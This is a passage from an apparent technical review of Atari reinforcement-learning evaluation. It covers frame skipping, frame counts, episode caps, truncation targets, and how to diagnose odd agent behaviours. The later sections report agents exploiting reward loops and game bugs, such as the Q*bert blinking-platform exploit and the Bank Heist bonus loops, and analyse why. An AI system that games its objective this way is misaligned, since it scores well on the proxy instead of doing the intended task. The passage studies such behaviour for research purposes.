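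In the toy task, Hessel and colleagues' agent learned how many times to repeat each action and did very well. They then tested the idea on 57 Atari games, where the agent chose an action and how long to hold it at every decision, up to 6 repeats. They compared it with an agent that always used 4 repeats and one that chose an action on every frame. All three learned their discount factors during training, so the agent without repeats could lengthen its horizon to compensate.

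The learned repeats did almost as well as the fixed 4. The agent without repeats kept up with the other two for the first 100 million frames, but then stopped improving while they continued to improve. In games such as Ice Hockey, Robotank and Double Dunk, it learned steadily and then levelled off abruptly. Hessel and colleagues think poorer exploration may be the cause.

Another possible cause is the length of the agents' training sequences. Each update used 150 consecutive decisions from every copy of the game, which is 10 seconds of play with 4 repeats but only 2.5 seconds without any. The agent without repeats therefore had less time to connect an action with its result. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but it does show that 4 is a good compromise across many games, since an agent that could vary the number of repeats gained nothing overall.

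### A skip of 16 by accident

Software can apply frame skipping in two places. The ALE has its own skip, which is 4 by default, and many training setups add a wrapper that also repeats each action 4 times. If both are active, each action the agent chooses lasts 16 frames.

The mistake is easy to make because of a change in Gym, a library many researchers use to run Atari games. According to the Gym documentation, older versions of the games had variants with "NoFrameskip" in their names, which left the skipping to the wrapper. Version 5 dropped these names, and users must now set the skip with an argument. If a researcher moves old code to version 5 and forgets the argument, the code still runs, but it applies both the game's skip and the wrapper's.

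*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) discloses that its agents repeated each action for 16 frames. They trained for 10 million decisions, or 160 million frames. The published agents in its main comparison trained for 50 million decisions at 4 frames each, or 200 million frames. The new method therefore used a fifth of the decisions but 80% of the game time. The paper acknowledges that this comparison involves fewer decisions under coarser control and doesn't show that the method learns from less data.

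The accident matters less for comparisons within the paper, because all of its agents used the same skip. On ten games, its standard agent, without the new reward bonus, had an average median score of 142.7% of the human reference, and the agent with the basic bonus had 146.6%. The published agent that used the same algorithm, PPO, had a median of 82.0% on 49 games. A stronger network probably explains much of that larger gap, but the skip of 16 could also have raised or lowered the scores, and the paper's main ablations don't vary it.

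Applying a four-frame skip twice makes each action last 16 frames. With a discount factor of 0.99, this stretches the horizon from 6.7 to 27 seconds. It also reduces the maximum clipped reward from 15 to 3.75 per second, because the code clips the total over all 16 frames.

Doubled skips can also bring back the Space Invaders problem. If the built-in skip returns only its last frame, the wrapper receives frames 4, 8, 12 and 16 and merges the last two. Frames 12 and 16 are both even, so an object drawn only on odd frames appears in neither. A researcher can detect a doubled skip by counting the frames the emulator advances per decision.

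### Random skips in Gym

Early Gym versions of the Atari games repeated each action for a random number of frames, so that an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The user sets a range, and at each decision the software draws a whole number that can equal the lower limit but not the upper one. A range of 2 to 5 therefore gives 2, 3 or 4 frames with equal probability, an average of 3.

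Machado and colleagues object that random skips make the effective discount factor random. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ discounts the future by 1% per decision, whether 2 or 4 frames have passed, so the discount factor per frame is about 0.995 for a 2-frame skip and 0.9975 for a 4-frame skip. To discount correctly, the training code would have to raise a fixed per-frame factor $\gamma_f$ to the number of frames that passed, so it would need to know that number.

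For distant rewards, the randomness mostly averages out. A reward 600 frames away is about 200 decisions ahead, usually give or take 4, so its weight is between about 0.129 and 0.139. The lower average skip has a larger effect, since a fixed skip of 4 would give the same reward a weight of 0.22. Two agents with the same $\gamma$ and training code therefore have different objectives if one uses random skips and the other a fixed skip of 4.

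Random skips also make movement less predictable, because the same action can move a paddle for two frames or four. Machado and colleagues add that the agent still can't react during a skip, and that its chosen action always starts immediately. They recommend sticky actions instead, which add randomness without changing the number of frames per decision.

### Counting frames and counting decisions

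A skip of 4 produces two frame counts for the same amount of training, one 4 times the other. *Go-Explore* (2019), which presents a method for games that are hard to explore, calls all the frames the emulator produces "game frames" and those the agent sees and acts on "training frames". It notes that readers sometimes can't tell which of the two a paper reports.

The standard budget of 200 million frames includes every frame of the game and equals 50 million decisions. The "100k" benchmark, which tests how well agents learn from little data, is named for its 100,000 decisions, which equal 400,000 frames. The standard budget is therefore 500 times as large, although the names suggest 2,000 times.

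| Budget | Decisions | Game frames | Game time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "100k" benchmark | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.9 hours |
| 40 million frames | 10 million | 40 million | 7.7 days |
| 200 million frames | 50 million | 200 million | 38.6 days |
| 10 million steps with a skip of 16 | 10 million | 160 million | 30.9 days |

Machado and colleagues also give about 38 days for 200 million frames. Castro's paper has 38 hours, which must be a slip.

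The word "frame" is ambiguous in the first DQN paper. Mnih and colleagues trained for 10 million frames and kept the most recent million in the replay memory. The training amounts to 46 hours of play if they counted game frames, or almost eight days if they counted the agent's decisions. The replay memory stores one entry per decision, which favours the second reading, but the paper doesn't settle the question.

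Machado and colleagues recommend including skipped frames in the count, because the time scale on which an agent acts is part of the algorithm. Counting decisions instead would make an agent look more efficient just for holding each action longer. However, when training is limited to a fixed number of frames, an agent with a longer skip has fewer decisions to learn from.

The unit matters for other settings as well. While exploring, Go-Explore repeats its previous action with 95% probability on each training frame, so an action lasts about 20 training frames on average, which is 80 game frames or 1.3 seconds. Applying the 95% to game frames instead would shorten the average to a third of a second.

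## Limits on how long an episode may last

An episode cap limits the time in which an agent can collect points, so it can change the reported score, in a few games by a factor of six or more. During training, the cap can also stop an episode before the game ends, and the training code then has to assign a value to the state where play stopped. The cap's effect on learning is usually small at DQN's discount factor and grows quickly at higher ones.

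### From five minutes to 100 hours

Bellemare and colleagues capped episodes at five minutes because of games like Tennis, where an agent can stall forever by refusing to serve. Agents have a reason to stall, since a baseline that did nothing got the best results in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape by never losing a point.

The cap also kept their experiments manageable. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes instead of a fixed number of frames, so five-minute episodes limited training to 90 million frames. They also tested planning agents, which tried future moves in a copy of the emulator for about 15 seconds before each action. At one action every 5 frames, a five-minute game has 3,600 actions and took about 15 hours to play. A 30-minute game would have taken almost four days.

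Later researchers chose other limits. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, most recent work at the time, including the Rainbow paper, allowed 30 minutes, while Machado and colleagues allowed five. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) also used 30 minutes, given as 27,000 decisions or 108,000 frames. Pohlen and colleagues ended training episodes after 50,000 steps, a limit they took from Ape-X. That is 56 minutes if a step is a decision, or 14 if it is a frame.

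Toromanoff and colleagues argue for no cap at all. In practice they set a limit of 100 hours.

| Cap | Frames | Decisions at a skip of 4 | Most episodes that fit in 200 million frames, if all reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 18,000 | 4,500 | 11,111 |
| 30 minutes | 108,000 | 27,000 | 1,851 |
| 100 hours | 21.6 million | 5.4 million | 9 |

### How the cap can reverse a ranking

Suppose agent A earns 1,000 points a minute and never dies, while agent B earns 2,000 a minute and always dies after 8 minutes. With a cap of $c$ minutes, an agent that scores at rate $v$ and survives for $L$ minutes gets

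$$\text{game score} = v \times \min(c, L)$$

If agent A scores 1,000 points a minute and never dies, and agent B scores 2,000 points a minute but dies after eight minutes, the cap on episode length determines which agent scores higher. Under a five-minute cap, B leads by 10,000 points to 5,000. A overtakes B at 16 minutes and leads by 30,000 to 16,000 under a 30-minute cap. Without a cap, A's score has no limit. Scores under a short cap mostly reflect how fast an agent earns points, and lengthening the cap gives more weight to how long it survives.

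The training objective favours B whatever the cap. At 15 decisions per second, A earns 1.11 points per decision and B earns 2.22. With a discount factor of 0.99 and raw rewards, their values are about 111 and 222. B's value falls below A's only in the last five seconds before B dies. Uncapped scores therefore measure something quite different from what an agent trained with this discount factor learned to maximise.

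The best strategy also depends on how much time is left. If one agent could play in either style, its best plan for a 30-minute game would be to play safely like A for 22 minutes and then like B for 8, scoring 38,000 points. It would need to know the remaining time to follow that plan, and the standard Atari pipeline doesn't give the network that information.

### One set of agents under three limits

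Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN once and recorded their scores at 5 minutes, at 30 minutes and without a time limit. Because the agents were the same, the differences in score come only from the time limit. The table shows scores for some of the games.

| Game | Agent | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Rainbow | 129,392 | 858,765 | Still scoring after 100 hours |
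| Atlantis | Rainbow-IQN | 130,475 | 839,433 | Still scoring after 100 hours |
| Asteroids | Rainbow-IQN | 30,839 | 159,426 | Still scoring after 100 hours |
| Defender | Rainbow | 18,525 | 30,976 | Still scoring after 100 hours |
| Video Pinball | Rainbow | 96,345 | 656,572 | 2,197,678 |
| Enduro | Rainbow | 370 | 2,333 | 6,044 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Rainbow | 4,738 | 4,738 | 4,738 |

In Atlantis, Rainbow scores 6.6 times as much when it plays six times as long. Toromanoff and colleagues describe Atlantis and Enduro as easy games in which the agent never dies and the score is roughly proportional to time. Their figures fully support this only for Atlantis, because uncapped Enduro games did end. They lasted about 78 minutes on average, assuming Rainbow kept scoring at the same rate. Rainbow can play Defender for 100 hours, but it scored only 1.7 times as much in 30 minutes as in five.

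Most games don't depend on the cap this much. In 35 of the 61 games, Rainbow's average score was the same with a five-minute cap as with none. Removing a 30-minute cap changed its score in only four games: Atlantis, Defender, Enduro and Video Pinball.

The summary figures cover the 58 games that have a human world record, scaled so that random play is 0% and the record is 100%.

| Agent | Cap | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
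|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Rainbow | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Rainbow | None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| Rainbow-IQN | None | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Rainbow-IQN's median score with a five-minute episode cap equals Rainbow's with a 30-minute cap. If one paper reported the first result and another reported the second, the two agents would look equally good, although Rainbow-IQN has the higher median at every cap.

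Without a cap, an agent that never stops scoring has no finite score, so Toromanoff and colleagues set such games to 200% of the record when they compute the mean. For Rainbow, these games are Atlantis and Defender, where it scored about 8% and 0.4% with the 30-minute cap. The two substitutions account for about nine tenths of the rise in its mean from 17.09% to 24.54%. The 200% figure is arbitrary, and a different choice would change the mean but affect the median much less. The median still rises without the cap because Defender moves from the bottom half of the games to the top.

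Changing the cap also reverses some rankings. In Air Raid, Atlantis, Defender and Enduro, Rainbow-IQN leads at five minutes and Rainbow leads at 30. In Amidar, Rainbow leads at five minutes and Rainbow-IQN leads at 30. Most of these gaps are a few percent and come from a single training run per agent, so they are weak evidence of which algorithm is better, but they show that the choice of cap can decide a close comparison.

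### Bunching at the cap

Toromanoff and colleagues object to a cap mainly because it makes strong agents hard to tell apart. They point out that Ape-X, Rainbow and IQN have almost the same published scores in games such as Atlantis and Video Pinball. Because all three agents survive for the full 30 minutes, the researchers attribute the remaining differences to minor variations, not better algorithms. As agents improve, this happens in more games.

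Pohlen and colleagues collected Atlantis scores of 826,660 for Rainbow, 920,214 for DQfD (an agent that learns partly from human recordings), 944,498 for Ape-X and 1,057,522 for their own larger agent. The highest is 28% above the lowest, which is a small gap for Atari but may still reflect a real difference in scoring speed. Once an agent survives until the time limit, its score can measure only how fast it earns points.

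Human normalisation magnifies these modest differences. The average human in the same comparison scored 29,028 and random play 13,463, so the lowest- and highest-scoring agents have normalised scores of about 5,200% and 6,700%. This gap of roughly 1,500 percentage points in one game would change a mean over 42 games by 35 points.

A cap also distorts comparisons with human records, which players set over several hours. The Atlantis record is 10,604,840 points, and Rainbow, which usually scores about 29,000 points a minute, would need about six hours to match it. At that rate, a 30-minute cap limits Rainbow to about 8% of the record, however safely it plays.

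### Atlantis scores that don't fit into 30 minutes

The highest Atlantis score that Toromanoff and colleagues found in the literature was 2,311,815, from the 2017 paper that introduced PPO. They call the score almost certainly wrong because it seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes. At Rainbow's average scoring rate, it would take about 80 minutes.

This argument rests on plausibility, since an agent could in principle score faster than Rainbow. It is still fairly strong, because even the best of the Atlantis scores above averages only 35,000 points a minute over half an hour. The simplest explanation is that the PPO agents played for longer than 30 minutes, which would make the score correct for a different test.

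C51 is an agent that predicts the whole distribution of future rewards, and it became one of Rainbow's six components. Toromanoff and colleagues report that its paper first contained wrong results for the same reason, and that an erratum followed. Readers can spot such an error only in a game like Atlantis, where points come steadily enough to check the total score against the time.

### Two update targets at the cap

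The cap also affects learning, because DQN has to compute a target for the last step before play stops. If the code treats the cap as a termination, the target is $y = r$, as at game over. If it treats the cap as a truncation, it bootstraps as on any other step, and the target is $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$.

Suppose an agent in Atlantis earns a clipped reward of 1 on every fifth decision and never dies. With a discount factor of 0.99, every state is worth about $0.2/(1-0.99) = 20$. If the cap falls on a step without a reward, the target is $0.99 \times 20 = 19.8$ when the cap is treated as truncation and 0 when it is treated as termination. The target of 0 is wrong because the agent would have kept scoring.

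Truncation also requires the right next screen $s'$. When play stops, the software resets the game, and careless code may store the opening screen of the next game as $s'$. The network would then learn that the old game leads to a new one. The code has to keep the final screen of the old game and compute the target from that.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue that the correct target at the time limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If it is, as in a match of fixed length, no reward follows the limit and $y = r$ is right. The agent then also needs to know the remaining time, since the same screen is worth less when less time is left. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the agent should bootstrap at the limit, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

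A two-state task shows why an agent needs a clock. The agent can wait in the first state for 0 points, or jump to the second for 1 point and then lose 1 point on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent without a clock can't learn this plan for any episode longer than one step, and its best option is never to jump.

### What goes wrong when the targets conflict

An agent that can't see the elapsed time gets two different targets for the same situation, depending on whether the time limit fell there. Its estimate ends up near the average of the two.

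Pardo and colleagues worked this out for a small grid with a 50-point goal in one corner and a 20-point goal in the opposite one. Each move costs a point, and an episode lasts at most three steps from a random start. A square next to the 50-point goal is worth 49. From a square one move further away, the target is $-1 + 0.99 \times 49 = 47.5$ when the agent still has time, and −1 when the step is its last. Since one step in three is the last, the learned value is

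$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 47.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-1) = 31.3$$

This value is too low if the limit is only a training convenience, and too high for an agent with one step left if the limit is part of the task. The agent learned to always head for the closest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. An agent with a clock learned to stay put when it had too little time to reach a goal. An agent with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to go for the more valuable goal, which is the best policy when time is unlimited.

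They found the same on simulated robots trained with PPO, using ten runs per task. Hopper is a one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward without falling. Agents trained on episodes of 300 steps were then tested on episodes of up to a million steps. The bootstrapping agent did significantly better than the standard one, even when the standard agent trained on episodes of 1,000 steps. With training episodes of only 200 steps, the bootstrapping agent still learned to hop for a million steps, or two hours. When the limit was part of the task and the agent could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance and caused a fall that no longer mattered.

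Replay memory can make it more harmful to treat timeouts as terminations. As an agent improves, it reaches the time limit in different situations, so the terminations in its stored experience go out of date. In a grid task with a 200-step limit, larger memories badly hurt learning when the agent treated timeouts as terminations, but memory size made almost no difference when it bootstrapped at the limit.

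### How much this matters at DQN's discount factor

Pardo and colleagues didn't test Atari games, but they suggest that agents that aren't told how much time remains do well on them partly because the ALE's five-minute limit is so long that agents hardly ever reach it. That argument is weaker for later, stronger agents. Rainbow's scores changed after the five-minute mark in 26 of 61 games, so at least some of its episodes in each of those games ran longer. The 30-minute limit still affects few games.

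Their other suggestion, that a small discount factor reduces the harm, is a better reason. Suppose an agent earns reward at a steady rate and the cap is $n$ decisions away. Rewards after the cap then make up a share $\gamma^n$ of the current value. A termination target would remove this share if the network could tell exactly how much time was left.

| Time left before the cap | Decisions | Share lost at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Share lost at $\gamma = 0.999$ |
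|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 75 | 47% | 93% |
| 30 seconds | 450 | 1.1% | 64% |
| 1 minute | 900 | 0.01% | 41% |
| 5 minutes | 4,500 | Practically 0 | 1.1% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 400 frames, and the cap affects only about the last half minute before it. That is a tenth of a five-minute episode and less than 2% of a 30-minute one. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Pohlen and colleagues used, a five-minute cap would affect the entire episode.

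In many games the network can't tell the time, because the screen looks much the same in minute 2 and minute 29. If a given screen is equally likely at any point in an episode of $T$ decisions, then a fraction $1/T$ of its updates use the termination target. The learned value is then

$$Q = r + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right) Q'$$

where $Q'$ is the value of the next situation. This has the same effect as a slightly smaller discount factor. For a 30-minute cap, 0.99 becomes 0.98996, which lowers the value of a steady stream of rewards by 0.4%. For a five-minute cap the loss is 2.2%. At 0.999 the losses are 3.6% and 18%.

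A uniform loss of 2% will rarely change which action looks best. For an agent trained with DQN's settings, a wrong target at the cap therefore matters much less than the same target at every lost life, which occurs several times per game. The error at the cap matters more for agents with long horizons. Pardo and colleagues found that PPO without a clock often diverged drastically on the robot tasks when they removed discounting.

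Papers don't always state whether their learning targets bootstrap at the cap. Fujimoto and colleagues write that the environment "terminates" at game over or after 27,000 decisions, which leaves unclear what their code did. With their discount factor of 0.99, the choice probably made little difference.

A cap can also affect learning by changing the training data. An agent that always stops after five minutes never trains on later play, so a longer test game may take it into situations it has never seen. Without a cap, one very long game can fill DQN's replay memory, which holds a million decisions, because 100 hours of Atlantis produce 5.4 million. With a 30-minute cap, a full memory always contains experience from at least 37 games. Pardo and colleagues recommend time limits in training, even when the task itself has none, because resets make the agent's experience more varied. Nobody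 seems to have measured how much these resets help on Atari. Toromanoff and colleagues didn't test this, because they changed only the length of the test.

### Stopping after five minutes without a reward

When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the cap, the emulator sometimes froze in Battle Zone and, less often, in Yars' Revenge. Once it froze, more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. They write that one such freeze can ruin a whole training run. They found the bug by chance and expect that other games may have it.

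"Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?" proposes SABER, a standard for testing Atari agents that limits the time without reward instead of the total time. An episode ends when the agent has received no reward for 18,000 frames, or five minutes. This ends frozen games and Tennis matches in which nobody serves, while an agent that keeps scoring in Atlantis can continue.

They also argue that the original Tennis problem doesn't justify a cap. Random play in Tennis and Pitfall loses far more points than it wins, so agents learn to do nothing whether or not the episode has a time limit. Consistent with this, their Rainbow agent scored exactly 0 in both games at all three limits.

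The rule can cut off an agent that is making progress in a game with rare rewards, and it can't stop an agent that keeps collecting the same small reward forever. It would also end some games in which the agent only needs to press a key to continue. In the Breakout example from the discussion of lost lives, the longest average wait to launch the ball was 4.4 minutes, and about a third of waits with that average would last longer than five minutes.

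When an episode is cut off after five minutes without reward, treating the cutoff as termination or truncation matters less than it does at an ordinary time cap. If the game is frozen, no reward would follow, so both should lead to the same value. They differ only when the agent would have scored again.

Longer games also make it easier to reach a million points, where the score counter in Asterix returns to zero and the agent receives a huge penalty. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. They note that a weaker agent can get a higher reported score than a stronger one that has passed a million points. None of the 61 games has a genuine reward below −1,000, so they recommend ignoring any penalty larger than that.

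### Reasons to keep a cap

The no-reward rule deals with frozen games, but endless games can still take a lot of computation. Bellemare and colleagues measured the emulator's top speed at about 6,000 frames per second. At that speed, a 100-hour game takes an hour to emulate, not counting the time the network needs to compute actions. It also uses 21.6 million frames, more than a tenth of the standard training budget. Toromanoff and colleagues list Atlantis as endless for Rainbow-IQN after only 10 million frames of training, so the 100-hour game can't have been part of that training and must have required extra computation.

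*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* defends the 30-minute cap for a different reason. With limited time, an agent has to find a good way of playing and also collect points quickly. Without a cap, speed no longer affects the score once an agent stops dying. An agent that earns 10 points a minute in an endless game then ties with one that earns 10,000, because both scores are infinite. This seems a fair defence against the complaint about bunching, since capped scores in Atlantis still rank agents by speed even though they are close together.

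Neither argument supports one particular length. Thirty minutes has the practical advantage that many published scores already use it. Recording the score at several points in the same game, as Toromanoff and colleagues did, requires no more play than running the game to the longest cap alone.

### Caps in papers from 2025 and 2026

The 30-minute cap is still in use, partly because it is the default in the ALE's software. *Meta-learning how to Share Credit among Macro-Actions* (2025), which studies agents that choose whole sequences of actions at once, lists a maximum of 108,000 frames per episode. Its training episodes also end when a life is lost, so the agents rarely train on an unbroken stretch of that length.

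*Physical Atari* (2026), which presents a platform for robots that learn to play Atari games in real time, lists a maximum of 18,000 frames without reward, the same limit as in SABER.

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) sets a much shorter limit. It tests vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on 20 Atari games without any training on them. Each run lasts exactly 30 seconds of game time, and if the game ends early it restarts at once. The emulator pauses while the model decides what to do.

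A fixed window of play was chosen because, when an episode lasts until the player dies, a small addition to the prompt about staying alive can change both the length of the game and the score. This makes it harder to measure how well the model understands movement on the screen. The fixed window gives every model the same amount of play and reduces the variation between runs.

With restarts, an agent that dies loses only its progress and the time it takes to get going again. In the example above, agent B would beat agent A by 1,000 points to 500, and A's ability to survive forever would give it no advantage. The window may also be shorter than its name suggests. Fu and colleagues count 30 frames per second, but the console drew 60, so 900 frames would be only 15 seconds of play at the original speed.

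## Whether an odd learned behaviour comes from the preprocessing

Atari agents sometimes settle on behaviour that looks foolish to a human player, such as staying on the first level, collecting the same bonus repeatedly, or never serving in Tennis. The preprocessing can cause this by changing what the agent maximises. But the agent may also have failed to learn something better, or the game itself may award more points for the odd behaviour.

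### A test with three outcomes

The test compares the odd policy with a better-known one, such as the way a good human plays. It calculates each policy's training objective (the discounted sum of clipped rewards up to the termination signal) and its game score.

| Odd policy's training objective | Odd policy's game score | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | The training settings changed the goal |
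| Lower | Lower | Learning or exploration failed |
| Higher | Higher | The game score itself rewards the behaviour |

If the odd policy has a lower training objective but a higher score, the agent has found a better way to play by luck.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how altering a game's observations, actions or rewards can make it learnable but replaces the true objective with a proxy. A researcher can check for this without training another agent, by using recordings of play to compare the odd policy's return with that of another policy. To find the setting responsible, the researcher recalculates both returns with one setting undone at a time, for example by using raw points, continuing the sum past lost lives or raising the discount factor to 1. If one of these changes reverses the ranking, the odd policy's lead depends on that setting.

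Discounting belongs on that list although it isn't one of the four preprocessing settings. In River Raid, the player flies a jet that constantly burns fuel and loses a life when it runs out. Toromanoff and colleagues report that shooting a fuel container earns points at once, while collecting it lets the player fly for longer. They report that agents don't learn to treat the fuel as a bonus and so die quickly, which they attribute to the agents' lack of human background knowledge.

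Discounting could produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent earns 0.2 clipped reward per decision, so that continued play has a discounted value of 20, and a lost life ends the episode. Shooting the container gives 1 now. If the tank would otherwise run dry $k$ decisions from now, collecting the container preserves later play worth $20 \times 0.99^k$. This is more than 1 only if the tank would run dry within 298 decisions, or about 20 seconds. With more fuel left, an agent that maximises the training objective shoots the container, even if collecting it would give a much higher score. Toromanoff and colleagues trained without life-loss termination, so an empty tank reduces the return even less.

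### Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs ladders to rescue her joey and also earns points by collecting fruit and punching monkeys. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to earn easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. They blame poor exploration and suggest that clipping might make the problem worse, because reaching a new level may give a larger reward, which clipping reduces to 1.

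Clipping can explain the behaviour only if climbing is worth more points than staying. Toromanoff and colleagues give no point values, but *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that the game can reward an agent more for punching monkeys than for saving the joey. If that is right, the agent would have a reason to stay even with raw points, and the problem is the game's scoring.

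The HackAtari software alters Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. One of its versions of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts, so the player can climb safely. People who had practised on the original game averaged 2,344 points on it and 12,200 on the safe version. An agent trained on the original game with PPO averaged 1,838 on it and 0 on the safe version. PPO agents trained on the safe version from the start also scored 0, the same as random play.

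This last result points to failed exploration. An agent that never scores gets the same rewards with and without clipping, because clipping leaves 0 unchanged. Delfosse and colleagues likewise say that the agents did not learn to reach the end of the level because they never saw a reward for it. But they trained the agents for only 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual number, and the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that found the joey in the original game would still go back to punching monkeys.

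Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on the positions of objects instead of pixels. A person can guide these agents by removing irrelevant information and adding rewards based on relations between objects, such as the distance between them. In Kangaroo, this guidance gave agents a reason to climb, and they completed the level in 100% of the evaluation. Agents can therefore learn the intended behaviour when the rewards encourage it. However, the added reward changes the goal and gives the agent feedback long before it reaches the joey, so the result is consistent with both a faulty game score and failed exploration.

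### Loops in Bank Heist and similar games

In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through a series of cities and robs banks. Toromanoff and colleagues report that their agent discovered that bonuses reappear when the level changes. It then collected the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out, without reaching a good score. Entering a new city also refills the fuel tank, which keeps the car running.

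Whether clipping causes such a loop depends on how often and how much each way of playing pays. Suppose the loop earns $b$ points every $m$ decisions, and better play earns $R$ points every $n$ decisions, with $R$ larger than $b$. Leaving discounting aside, clipping makes the agent prefer the loop if it pays more often ($n > m$). The game score favours better play if $R/n > b/m$. The settings have therefore changed the goal when

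$$1 < \frac{n}{m} < \frac{R}{b}$$

If $n/m$ is below 1, the loop gives a lower total under both sums, so the agent has failed to learn. If $n/m$ is above $R/b$, the loop gives a higher total under both, so the game's scoring is the cause.

As an invented example, suppose the loop earns 10 points every 30 decisions and better play earns 50 points at a time, so $R/b$ is 5. If better play earns its points every 60 decisions, $n/m$ is 2, and the loop earns more clipped reward even though better play has the higher score. If better play earns them every 20 decisions, it has both the higher clipped reward and the higher score. If it earns them every 200 decisions, $n/m$ is 6.7 and the loop is ahead on both measures.

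The poor score in Bank Heist suggests that the game score isn't at fault, which leaves clipping and failed learning. Toromanoff and colleagues give neither the size of the bonus nor the time between rewards, so we can't tell from their account which of the two is responsible. They don't attribute the behaviour to clipping, which they discuss as a separate reason for poor scores, with Bowling as the example.

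The time limit also affects the diagnosis. An endless loop that gives 10 points every two seconds would earn 9,000 points in half an hour and 1.8 million in 100 hours, so with a long enough limit, looping would give a high game score. However, Rainbow's Bank Heist score was the same with a 30-minute limit as with none, so the agent earned nothing after the first half hour. It is unclear from the description whether the loop appeared only in some training runs or at some stages of training, or whether the games ended for another reason.

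Toromanoff and colleagues report very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham, but they don't describe the individual loops. The inequality shows what a researcher would need to measure in each game.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch. They report that agents exploit the same shortcuts in the new games as in the ALE, for example in Kangaroo and Bank Heist. A quirk of the emulator is therefore an unlikely cause. Clipping remains a possible one, because their agents trained with clipped rewards in both sets of games.

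The same comparison gives weak evidence about life-loss termination. The JAXtari agents trained with it, and those of Toromanoff and colleagues trained without it. If both groups learned the same shortcuts, life-loss termination isn't necessary for learning them. But the two studies used different algorithms, and the JAXtari paper doesn't describe the Bank Heist shortcut in enough detail to confirm that it is the same one.

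### Doing nothing in Tennis and Pitfall

In Tennis and Pitfall, the agents of Toromanoff and colleagues learned to do nothing. This scores 0, which is better than random play whether or not rewards are clipped. But the test compares the behaviour with good play, and a good Tennis player scores above 0 in both cases. By this measure, the agents failed to explore or learn.

A simplified version of Tennis shows how an agent gets stuck. Suppose it gains 1 for winning a rally and loses 1 for losing one. If it wins with probability $p$, its expected reward per rally is

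$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

An agent that wins a tenth of its rallies loses 0.8 points on average each time it serves, so not serving is better until it can win more than half. It has to keep serving while it is losing to get that good. Reward clipping doesn't cause this, because the rewards are already 1 and −1.

Clipping could make the problem worse in Pitfall, where a treasure earns far more points than a mishap loses. A route with one treasure and three mishaps can raise the score but has a clipped return of −2. Doing nothing beats that route only under the clipped training objective, so clipping has changed the goal. A route with a treasure and no mishaps beats doing nothing with or without clipping. However, an agent that never finds a treasure gets only losses either way.

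Rainbow's scores of 0 in both games fit this explanation, but they don't come from an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see its effect), and they don't show whether a different time limit in training would have changed the behaviour.

### The Q\*bert bug

Some agents behave oddly because the game awards a lot of points for it. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks with an evolution strategy. In each round, the algorithm added random noise to the current network's parameters to make 798 variants and played one game with each. It then ranked the variants by game score and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50.

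The method used no discount factor, reward clipping or life-loss termination. Of the four settings, it kept only frame skipping and an episode cap of 25,000 steps, so its training objective was almost the same as the game score.

In Q\*bert, the player changes the colours of a pyramid's platforms by hopping on them. One agent completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms started to blink instead of the game moving on to the next level, and the agent quickly collected close to 1 million points before the time limit. The same network failed to do this in 22 of 30 test games, so its average was 263,242. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

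Exploiting the bug earns a higher game score than ordinary play, and the agent was trained to maximise that score, so the behaviour comes from the score rather than the preprocessing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that even the original developers of Q\*bert, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

In another solution, the agent waited until an enemy was next to it and then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points to replace the life it had lost, and the agent kept repeating this. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let episodes continue after a lost life so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. Life-loss termination, the standard preprocessing, would have made this loop less attractive and might have prevented it. It could have hidden the loop's reward completely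 if the points arrived after the life was lost.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw something similar with unclipped rewards. Their best Space Invaders agent hit the mothership every time it appeared, and their Alien agent picked up an item that made it invincible and then went to where enemies appear. They attribute both behaviours to the lack of clipping, which drew agents towards large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the game's main goal. Yet in Seaquest, where the submarine must surface for oxygen, most of their agents dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and soon ran out of air. They describe this as an easy solution that the method struggles to escape, so learning can fail even when rewards are neither clipped nor discounted.

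Machado and colleagues remark that agents can raise their score by looping on small rewards, and conclude that a high score isn't necessarily a sign of progress in AI. These results support their remark about looping.

### A shortcut in Pong that both sums miss

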